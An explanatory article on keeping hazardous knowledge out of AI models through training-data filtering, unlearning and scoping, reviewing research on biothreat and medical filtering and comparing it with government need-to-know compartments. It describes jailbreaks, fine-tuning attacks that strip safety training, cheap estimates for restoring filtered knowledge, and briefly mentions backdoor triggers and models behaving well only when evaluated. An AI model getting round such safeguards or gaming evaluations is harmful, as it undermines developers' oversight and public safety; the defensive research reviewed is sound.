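# Restricting what an AI system knows as a safety strategy, and what it costs

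## What it means to restrict what an AI system knows

Knowledge restriction is any measure that keeps an AI system from having certain information, as opposed to training the system not to use or reveal it. A developer might leave virology papers out of a model's training text, try to remove knowledge of virology from a trained model, train a model on only one line of work, or block certain documents from a model's searches. Developers hope that a system without a piece of information cannot act on it or pass it to a malicious user.

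Governments have restricted what their own employees know for much longer than developers have restricted what AI systems know, using secrecy levels and rules about who may read what. They have had time to learn how such rules go wrong, so their experience is useful to anyone considering similar restrictions for AI.

### How a language model comes to know things

Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

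Developers set the weights mainly in pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and at each position compare its prediction with the actual next token. The penalty for a bad prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. For the text "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if it gave 0.9. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. After many repetitions, the weights encode a good deal about Paris, and about viruses too, because such information makes the next token easier to predict. Developers don't enter the facts by hand, and the weights contain no labelled entry that they could later delete.

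Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. They do this to turn a predictor of internet text into an assistant that answers questions. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still use information it never learned if that information is in its context, the text available to it while it produces an answer. A user can paste in a report, or the software around the model can search a database or the web and insert the passages it finds, which is called retrieval. Knowledge in the weights is what the model learned in training and can recall without a document, while knowledge in context is what it is given or retrieves during a task. A model with no virology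 in its weights may still answer a virology question with a textbook in context, though how well depends on whether it has enough general biology to use the book.

A developer might want to remove skills and tendencies from a model as well as facts. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), by AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, posting as scasper, lists all three. A fact is a relationship between specific things, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A skill is proficiency at a procedure, such as writing a certain type of code. A tendency is something a model is inclined to do, such as deceive. Casper added skills after a reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that GPT-4's ability to program does not reduce to a list of facts.

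A model may know a lot about how confidence tricks work and have no disposition to play one. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, thought developers should want this combination, since a model needs the information to notice when a user is trying to trick it. Restricting a model's knowledge affects the facts it has, and its skills to the extent that they depend on facts and worked examples, but doesn't directly affect its dispositions.

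### Refusals and filters leave the knowledge in place

The usual safeguards restrict a model's outputs. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of dangerous requests and polite refusals, which makes it less likely to answer such requests. An output classifier is a separate model that reads the answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Neither method removes knowledge from the model's weights, so all of it is still available to an attacker who gets past them.

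In 2023 attackers got past safeguards fairly often. Casper had been taking notes on every paper about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but he stopped because there were too many. One group got bomb-making instructions from GPT-4. Others showed that a little extra fine-tuning, in one case on as few as ten examples, could undo safety training altogether, and that even harmless training data could do this.

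Casper argues that fine-tuning rewards and corrects only a model's outward behavior. A model that has learned to refuse gets full marks whether or not the information is still in its weights, so fine-tuning creates no pressure to remove it. He cites several studies of models' internal workings which found that fine-tuning changes them little, and he compares its effect to a thin wrapper around machinery that pretraining built. *Toward Robust Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes such alignment methods as superficial and entirely reversible by fine-tuning. Results from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to how easily current models can be jailbroken, but Casper's explanation has aged better because it depends on what the training rewards, not on which model is trained.

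It is also a problem for unlearning, a kind of knowledge restriction that changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, and Casper expected them to leave knowledge in the model for the same reason, citing a study that had found some remaining. A model that seems to have forgotten a subject may still contain the knowledge and only have learned not to show it.

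It takes some care to distinguish a model that has forgotten a subject from one that is avoiding the right answers. Gabe M, a reader of Casper's post, suggested using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. A model that knows nothing about a subject should score about 25% by chance. A model that scores well below that must know something about the right answers in order to avoid them. Gabe M therefore proposed a measure of forgetting that peaks at a test score of 25% and falls on both sides. For a test score *x*, it is the smaller of (1 − *x*)/0.75 and *x*/0.25. A model that scores 30% on virology after unlearning gets 0.93 on this measure, while one that scores 5% gets only 0.2.

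The overall mark is the forgetting score multiplied by the share of above-chance performance the model keeps in other subjects. If its scores in those subjects slip from 65% to 61%, the model has kept 0.36 of its original 0.40 above chance, or 90%, and the overall mark for the first model is about 0.84. (The percentages here are made up.) Gabe M added that testers should check the model's internal activity for the right answer, in case it is present there but the model doesn't output it.

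### Misuse, misbehavior and who holds the weights

One reason developers restrict a model's knowledge is to prevent misuse, in which a person gets the model's help with something like a biological weapon. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The laboratory skills for culturing a pathogen, for example, are needed to make vaccines as well as weapons, so restricting such knowledge often hinders legitimate work.

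The other risk is that a model itself acts harmfully, without a malicious user. A developer can train a model out of bad behavior that testers have seen, but some failures will not show up in any test before release. For example, someone may have planted a hidden trigger in the training data, or the model may behave well only while it is being evaluated. Casper argues that a model without abilities outside its intended purpose can do less damage in such cases, even if nobody foresaw them. His examples of subjects to consider removing include virology and nuclear physics, but also human psychology and some coding skills, which would help a misbehaving model more than a bomb-maker. Kwa's list also included a model's ability to escape or alter itself.

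How much restriction adds to safety depends on who holds the weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and users send in requests. The company can monitor those requests, block answers, close accounts and fix weaknesses as it finds them. Restriction is then one safeguard among several, and the company can keep a fuller version for customers it has vetted. But some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, and in 2023 researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of models including GPT-4.

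Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. They can then omit the output classifier and train away the refusals, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copy. Limits on retrieval also do little, because the user decides what goes into the context. The remaining safeguard is the absence of knowledge from the weights, so the most important measure is durability, or how much further training it takes to restore removed knowledge. An attacker who must collect a large set of specialist texts and pay for a long training run faces a harder task than one who needs ten examples, but can still recover the knowledge.

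That difference mostly concerns misuse, because a model that acts harmfully without being told to can do so wherever it runs, including inside the company that built it.

### How a government compartment works

In an invented example of the older practice, a navy laboratory builds a sensor that can detect very quiet submarines, and an official must decide how secret it is. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels for the United States, based on the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Under the order, the official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and if she has significant doubt about the level, she must choose the lower one. She concludes that a leak would let an adversary redesign its whole fleet, so she marks the sensor's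 design Top Secret and sets a date for its release, normally no more than 25 years away.

An engineer called Ward joins the project to write the sensor's software. After a background investigation, the government grants her a Top Secret clearance, which is a judgment that she can be trusted with material up to that level. The clearance alone doesn't give her access to the files. According to the IT Law Wiki, an online legal reference, the order's general conditions for access are eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning a task that requires the information. Ward needs the sensor's noise measurements for her task but not the patrol routes of the navy's own submarines, which are also Top Secret, so she never sees the routes.

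Some of the test recordings came from a spy, and anyone who read them closely might work out who the spy is. The agency puts them in a compartment, a body of information open only to people admitted to it. It gives the compartment a code word, say SALTMARSH, which appears next to the secrecy level on every page. Even an admiral with a Top Secret clearance may not read the recordings unless he is on the SALTMARSH list. Ward's supervisor argues that she needs them, a security officer briefs her, she signs another agreement, and her name goes into the register. Two years later she moves to a different project, signs once more and loses her access.

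Ward still remembers what she read, and security offices have no equivalent of unlearning. A compartment can only keep information from people who never had it, much as a developer can by leaving documents out of pretraining. Ward's clearance and her need to know also serve different purposes. For the clearance, investigators assessed her dispositions. The need-to-know rule applies even if they judged her correctly, and it limits the loss if they did not.

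Computer scientists applied this rule to software. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, and gave the military's need to know as an example. They wanted to guard against accidents as much as spying. A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and if someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to check. They also advised designers to list what is permitted and block everything else, rather than list what is forbidden. If a designer mistakenly leaves something off the permitted list, a user who needs it soon complains, but an omission from a forbidden list allows access and may well go unnoticed.

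Secrecy systems have three well-known failures. The first is over-classification, which is withholding information whose release would do no harm, or less harm than withholding it. The second is aggregation and inference, where people work out the withheld information from material they are free to see, sometimes because a collection reveals more than any single item in it. The third is that people sometimes do not get information they need.

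### From stunting to scoping

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains an early and widely read version of the idea as applied to AI. The book asks how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are, and it sorts the possible answers into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control, as defined on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection tries to restrict what it wants to do. This division resembles the one between Ward's need to know and her clearance.

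"Stunting", a form of capability control, means deliberately hampering a system. In a commentary for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, John Danaher gives slow hardware, reduced memory and limited data as examples. Bostrom saw a dilemma in this. If developers stunt the system too much, it is just another piece of dumb software, and if they stunt it too little, it may overcome the handicap. He was no more confident about limiting its data. Suppose developers let a system process only facts about peptide chemistry. A sufficiently intelligent system might infer other things from those facts, or the facts might bear on other fields in ways nobody had understood. Such a system might also get a long way by reasoning alone, with hardly any data. The last worry is about a hypothetical superintelligence. The first two apply to much more ordinary systems and are the same inference problem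 that security officers face.

Another objection is that stunting works only temporarily. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, because it helps only until someone less careful builds an unconstrained system that overtakes the stunted one. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic. The objection is strong against restriction as a permanent answer to superintelligence, but weaker against keeping weapons knowledge out of a model that millions of people use, where a few years' delay is worth having.

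Others took up the idea in the following years, including Eric Drexler, who in 2015 proposed limiting the information that specialized AI systems start with. Casper's 2023 post applied it to language models already in use. He argues that in high-stakes settings, a model should know only what it needs for its intended application. He calls this scoping. The intended application can be very broad, but in his view no application requires a model to know everything. An image generator, for example, can be useful for almost any purpose without being able to produce fake pornography of real people.

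Casper distinguishes between passive and active scoping. In passive scoping, which works like a whitelist, the model learns its task and the developer makes it incapable of everything else. In active scoping, which works like a blacklist, the developer picks particular subjects and removes them from the model. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice favors the whitelist, but the list of permitted subjects for a general assistant would be nearly endless, so developers who want to keep such a model useful tend to choose the blacklist. The subject they are trying to remove is the forget domain, and everything they are trying to leave intact is the retain domain.

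Casper's running example of a forget domain is knowledge that could help a bioterrorist. He says the model should fail a test on making pathogens, even when the questions are in a language with little training data, the user tries a jailbreak, or someone has fine-tuned the model on a small amount of dual-use biology. Ideally, it should be of no help even with the relevant papers in its context. It should also do better than an ordinary model told to pretend ignorance, which he considers a low bar, and it should still pass a high-school biology exam. No method he knew of in 2023 had been put through all of these tests. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Casper co-wrote, still treats the matter as unsettled.

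Some of Casper's readers doubted the aim itself. MiguelDev argued that a model trained only on harmless material would be like a rabbit, unable to protect itself from predators, and that it is better to teach a model about harm along with how to use the information. RogerDearnaley suggested keeping the bad examples in the training data, labeling them as bad, and having the model imitate only the good ones. That might produce a better-behaved model, but it would not protect against someone who has the weights and wants to extract the harmful information.

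The simplest form of scoping is to choose the training data. Casper thought it "likely a very underrated safety technique", but had two reservations. A model trained on strictly selected text may not be capable enough for the work people want from it. It may also learn dangerous things from text that looks harmless. A reader called aog gave an example of the second problem, saying that a model could become able to advise on biological weapons after training on ordinary biology textbooks, without any single document teaching it how. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea replied that removing the plainly dangerous documents would still help, because the model might then have to reason its way to the answer step by step in writing, where a monitor is more likely to catch it.

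## Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes text on a subject before a model trains on it, which is the earliest point at which active scoping can happen. The developer has to find the relevant text in a training set that can run to hundreds of millions of documents, rather than find the knowledge among a finished model's billions of weights. Testing whether the filter worked then requires training a new model. Because that is expensive, for years there was little public evidence on how well filtering works as a safeguard.

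Two groups published results in August 2025. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave the more detailed account in *Deep Ignorance*. They work mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Casper had argued for scoping two years earlier. They released their models, including an unfiltered one for comparison.

### From a keyword list to a new model

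O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked what they call biothreat proxy knowledge. These are facts about virology and laboratory technique that are harmless in themselves but close enough to weapons knowledge to stand in for it in experiments. They could start from the examples in an earlier project, which had collected 24,453 scientific papers on such topics and 66,360 on general biology.

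The pipeline starts with a keyword blocklist. To build it, a language model searched about 15,000 of the proxy papers for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. A second pass removed terms with no clear connection to biological risk, and the researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and so went straight into the training set. The check is a simple text search, so it takes very little compute even on 410 million documents.

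Filtering by keyword is imprecise. In one test, this list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which appear in plenty of harmless medical writing.

The flagged documents go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the web also contains lectures, news articles and exam questions, so they had another model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the classifier's training data.

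Developers must then choose a threshold, the probability above which the filter removes a document. A threshold of 0.5 treats missing a document as no worse than wrongly removing one. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used 0.0105, which removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1-in-95 chance of being on the subject. In the text for the last phase of training, the lower threshold removed 5% of documents and the higher one removed 2%. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list had flagged.

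The last step is to train a model from scratch on the remaining data, since an existing model has already learned the subject. Each of the group's models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which included extra science and question-answering text. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

Filtering added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. Training took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while building the classifier and running it over all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰. About two thirds of the filtering computation went to having a large language model label and write examples for the classifier, which a developer has to do only once per subject. Fixing a gap in the filter after training takes much more computation than filtering does, because the developer has to train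 the model again. One training run took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the group's computing contract for all its pretraining cost $476,000.

### Tests that a model can pass without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. On this test, a model that knows no biology can score well above 25%, the score that Gabe M's measure of forgetting assumes for an ignorant model. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and those models scored between 50% and 55%. Their own unfiltered model, which did see the questions, scored 53%.

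They made two stricter versions of the test. The first leaves out the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second hides the options so that the model can't compare them and pick the one that looks most like a right answer. They gave the model only the question, calculated how probable it found each possible answer, corrected for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice.

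On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and two filtered models scored 35% and 34%. With the options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the same two filtered models scored 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give. The filtered models lost little general knowledge, scoring 43% and 45% on the MMLU exam, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

The filtered models seem to have done badly because they lacked the facts, rather than because they had seen too little exam-style text, which the filter may also have removed. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed the same.

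### What "33%" means

The other group to publish that month, at Anthropic, chose a wider forget domain, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The group reported that filtering cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, with no significant drop in its other abilities.

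The score itself went from 33.7% to 30.8%, a fall of only 2.9 points. The 33% comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost 33% of the original's lead over chance. Measuring the loss this way is reasonable, but here it means dividing one small number by another, so small errors in the scores matter. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The unfiltered model also knew little to begin with, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of what filtering would remove from a more capable one.

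The same formula gives very different results for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, depending on the test. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, one filter removed 42% of the lead over chance and the other removed 50%. With the options hidden, one filter removed the whole lead and the other removed 84%. Chen and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions from the WMDP family and report no correction for shortcuts, so some of what their filtered model appeared to keep may have been skill at guessing.

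Chen and colleagues compared six ways to detect dangerous text, testing them on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful, did best, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples did nearly as well. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried using it to check what the small one had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used to rank the classifiers. If so, a developer can't judge a filter by its classifier's accuracy and has to train a model on the filtered data to see whether the filter works.

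### Filtering words instead of documents

Both groups removed whole documents. A news story about drought may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole story. A model can also learn from small fragments scattered across many documents. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it still learned some basic French, apparently from French phrases quoted in them.

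In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They chose to remove knowledge of medicine, which small models can learn well enough to test, and biology was the closest subject they wanted to keep. Only about 23% of the documents in their training text contained no medical tokens, so removing every document with any medical content would leave very little. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were about medicine, so removing them also discarded a similar amount of non-medical text.

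Nobody had labelled millions of individual tokens as medical or not, so Rathi and Radford got the labels from a language model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They found 600 that responded to medical topics and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier that takes little compute to imitate the labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program, but it still got about 11% of its labels wrong.

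They tried two ways to keep the model from learning from flagged tokens. In loss masking, the token stays in the text, but the training algorithm doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict it. In the sentence "the doctor treated her pneumonia with antibiotics and sent her home", the model never has to learn to predict "pneumonia" or "antibiotics", but it can use both words to predict "home". Removal does the same and also replaces each flagged token with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never encounters the word. This makes the surrounding text harder to follow than masking does, but it prevents the model from learning about medical words by using them as clues.

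Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and reported the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, where compute is the total amount of arithmetic in training. They first trained a series of unfiltered models and plotted each one's average penalty on medical text against its training compute. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line. They used this line to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same penalty as a filtered model. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that estimate. For the largest model, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

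Rathi and Radford increased the training text in step with the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it equivalent to a model with about 22 million. That is smaller than any model in their series, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to be extrapolated and should be treated as approximate. It also does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much compute to teach the model medicine.

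When Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly attributed it to contaminated food and named the bacterium. The model trained with document filtering also linked it to food but listed the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking cited bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal gave a repetitive account of cell division. On two medical exams, filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not lower scores in other subjects.

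Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models. The unfiltered models got better at medicine as their size increased, while the filtered ones improved much more slowly. This is encouraging for developers of much larger systems, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. Their largest model was tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at the size of a leading commercial model.

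In the same study, random errors in the labels quickly made filtering less effective. A developer with a poor classifier could compensate by removing far more text than necessary, if the model was large enough to learn everything else from what remained. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

### How much training brings the knowledge back

For open-weight models, the main attraction of filtering is its durability. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models, as an attacker might, on the 24,453 papers that had served as examples for the filter. They went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' scores rose during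 the attack but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless text from Wikipedia, the filtered ones learned no more about biological threats. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training by disrupting a model's internal activity on harmful text, quickly stopped working. But it did make a model worse at using dangerous papers in its context, whereas a filtered model could use them well.

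*Deep Ignorance* describes this as state-of-the-art resistance, and compared with earlier safeguards it was. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing it would cost less than $100. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this to be the total for all four runs, so one run would take close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

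The amount of computation supports their interpretation. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 8.32 operations per parameter per token in pretraining. At that rate, fine-tuning 6.86 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their chips performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in pretraining, so one such chip would finish in just under nine hours.

The $50 attack didn't fully succeed, because the filtered models were still behind at the end of it. But a run ten times as long would cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point, writing that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly do many more. So the price of compute will not stop a determined attacker, and whatever protection filtering offers must come from something else.

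O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty for an attacker lies in getting the data. The earlier project had spent more than $200,000 on its collection of papers and test questions, and instructions for real weapons should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. Maiwald and colleagues state that their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. But part of the $200,000 went to expert-written test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. In experiments on protein models, where most of the relevant data is public, Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance for about $80 or less. Filtering an open-weight model probably protects against people with no dataset and no technical skill, but it offers little protection against a well-organized group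 that has both.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on how researchers measure it. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the safeguards they compared it with. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text until each one predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Among their largest models, those trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as those treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method. Models trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and those trained with document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues had used, needed only 1.5 times as many.

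The results probably differ partly because the two groups set the attacker different goals. A model can get much better at predicting the text of medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it knows enough facts to pass an exam. A durability figure therefore means little without the test used to define recovery, and figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

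### Going further than leaving text out

If a model that has never read about a subject can still learn it later, perhaps a developer could make the subject harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their filtered models false facts, hoping that an attacker would then have to correct wrong beliefs as well as supply right ones. Anthropic researchers had earlier had some success changing a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents.

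O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways. The subtle version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that a layperson wouldn't notice. The drastic version kept the topic of each paragraph but replaced the specialist content with bits of school-level cell biology, which left the text close to nonsense. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training.

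The false papers didn't work. They slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test but often raised the models' scores on the other tests. This surprised the researchers, since false papers shouldn't teach true facts. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar with the language of biology, which helped the models guess. They also point out that the rewriting model handled each paper separately, so the errors in one didn't match the errors in another. A model trained on contradictory accounts of a virus may not learn any of them.

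Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, took a more direct approach, again with medicine as the forget domain. They first filtered out the most medical documents, up to 20% of the training text. They then used the most medical of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on these documents with the sign reversed, which makes the next token less probable. The ordinary steps continually repair the damage this does to everything else the model has learned.

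They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict as well as an unfiltered one.

| Safeguard | 113M-parameter model | 1.03B-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

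At the larger size, the attacker needed about 20 times as much text against suppression as against document filtering alone. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, whereas document filtering was no more durable in the large model than in the small one. This qualifies Rathi and Radford's encouraging result about scale, because filtering may leave a larger model further behind at first without making it any slower to catch up.

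Suppression had modest side effects. The largest model with suppression predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but did somewhat worse on biology questions than a model with document filtering alone. By the end of a longer attack, token filtering had caught up with suppression on questions from medical exams, so the 20-fold advantage doesn't apply to every measure.

Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model can appear much more ignorant than it is. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments and use it to shape the next one. When ordinary and reversed steps shared one record, the model seemed far worse at medicine than when each had its own. But nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of an attack, and the model had also become much worse at biology. A developer who measured only medical ability before release would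 have wrongly chosen the version with the shared record.

Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even their best result is small in absolute terms. The papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. If the papers were public, an attacker could download either number in an afternoon.

### Facts and tendencies

All of these experiments tried to remove factual knowledge. Developers have also filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text to try to make models behave better, with less success. O'Brien and colleagues examined two small models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one of them on filtered text. That model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the other, and it was easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers.

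O'Brien and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a detailed scientific fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen it can't easily reproduce it. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a bad request, requires no particular information, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, and the models they examined had only 1.7 billion parameters. But it fits the distinction Casper drew in 2023 between facts and tendencies, and it suggests that the readers who wanted to keep bad examples in the training data may have been right about conduct, though not about virology.

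The distinction also affects refusals, because a developer may want a model to recognize dangerous questions even if it can't answer them. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions more readily than models trained on unfiltered data.

### What developers say they do

Several large developers already filter their training data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues list 2025 documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta say they do this. The documents include the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (a system card, or model card, describes a model's testing and safety), the technical report on Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and OpenAI's cards for o3 and o4-mini and for its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the listed developers gives precise details of what it removed, how it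 did so, how much text it lost or how it checked the result.

Outsiders have little information about how training data is filtered, as the gpt-oss card shows. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the four kinds of weapon that Chen and colleagues dealt with.) This indicates that OpenAI used one set of filters for both a closed and an open-weight model, but the quoted passage gives no threshold, no share of documents removed and no comparison with an unfiltered version.

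Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright worries. She was also tired of hearing that the datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them, and her group's filter did process 410 million documents.

Filtering seems to have become common since then, or at least commonly mentioned. In 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues called it widely used in production models. Both groups cite developers' documents from 2024 and 2025, so they add little about how well the filters work. Chen and colleagues published a threshold, test scores and a comparison of classifiers, but they do not say whether Anthropic used the filter on any released Claude model.

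## Unlearning: removing knowledge after training

Filtering helps only if a developer knows what to remove before training begins, but testers often discover hazardous knowledge only in the finished model. Filtering at that point means paying for a second training run. Some developers can't do this, because owners of a deployed model often no longer have complete access to its training data (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, 2026). Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that alters the existing model.

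*K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, divides the methods into two families. Weight-based methods try to remove knowledge by changing the model's weights. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for example by altering its input or its internal activity. Inference-time methods do little harm to the model's other abilities, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention.

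### Two aims under one name

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data. Most early work was a response to privacy law, such as the European Union's right to be forgotten. If a patient asks a company to delete her medical record, the company may also have to undo the record's effect on its model. Researchers later applied the word to removing dangerous knowledge, copyrighted novels and toxic language.

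Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) that "unlearning" now covers two problems. They propose calling the patient's case untraining. Suppose *D* is the training data, *S* is the forget set (the examples the developer gives the method) and *A* is the training procedure. Untraining should produce a model indistinguishable from *A*(*D* without *S*), a model trained on everything except those examples. In unlearning proper, *S* is only a sample of a larger body of text on a subject, *S*-full. The target is *A*(*D* without *S*-full), a model trained on no text about the subject.

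Suppose the training data contains 50,000 virology papers and the developer picks 100 as the forget set. Perfect untraining would produce a model trained on the other 49,900, which would still retain its knowledge of virology. Unlearning has to generalize from the 100 papers to the rest, much as ordinary learning generalizes from examples. This makes unlearning harder than untraining, both to specify and to achieve. A developer can rarely list every relevant document, and the same 100 papers might represent influenza, vaccines or virology as a whole.

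A developer who uses unlearning for safety wants the wider removal. Triantafillou and colleagues warn that researchers who confuse the two problems choose the wrong measures of success. A model may pass a test of untraining and still answer questions about its forget set correctly, because it can work out the answers from other data. In that case, the removal has failed as a safeguard against weapons.

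### How RMU works

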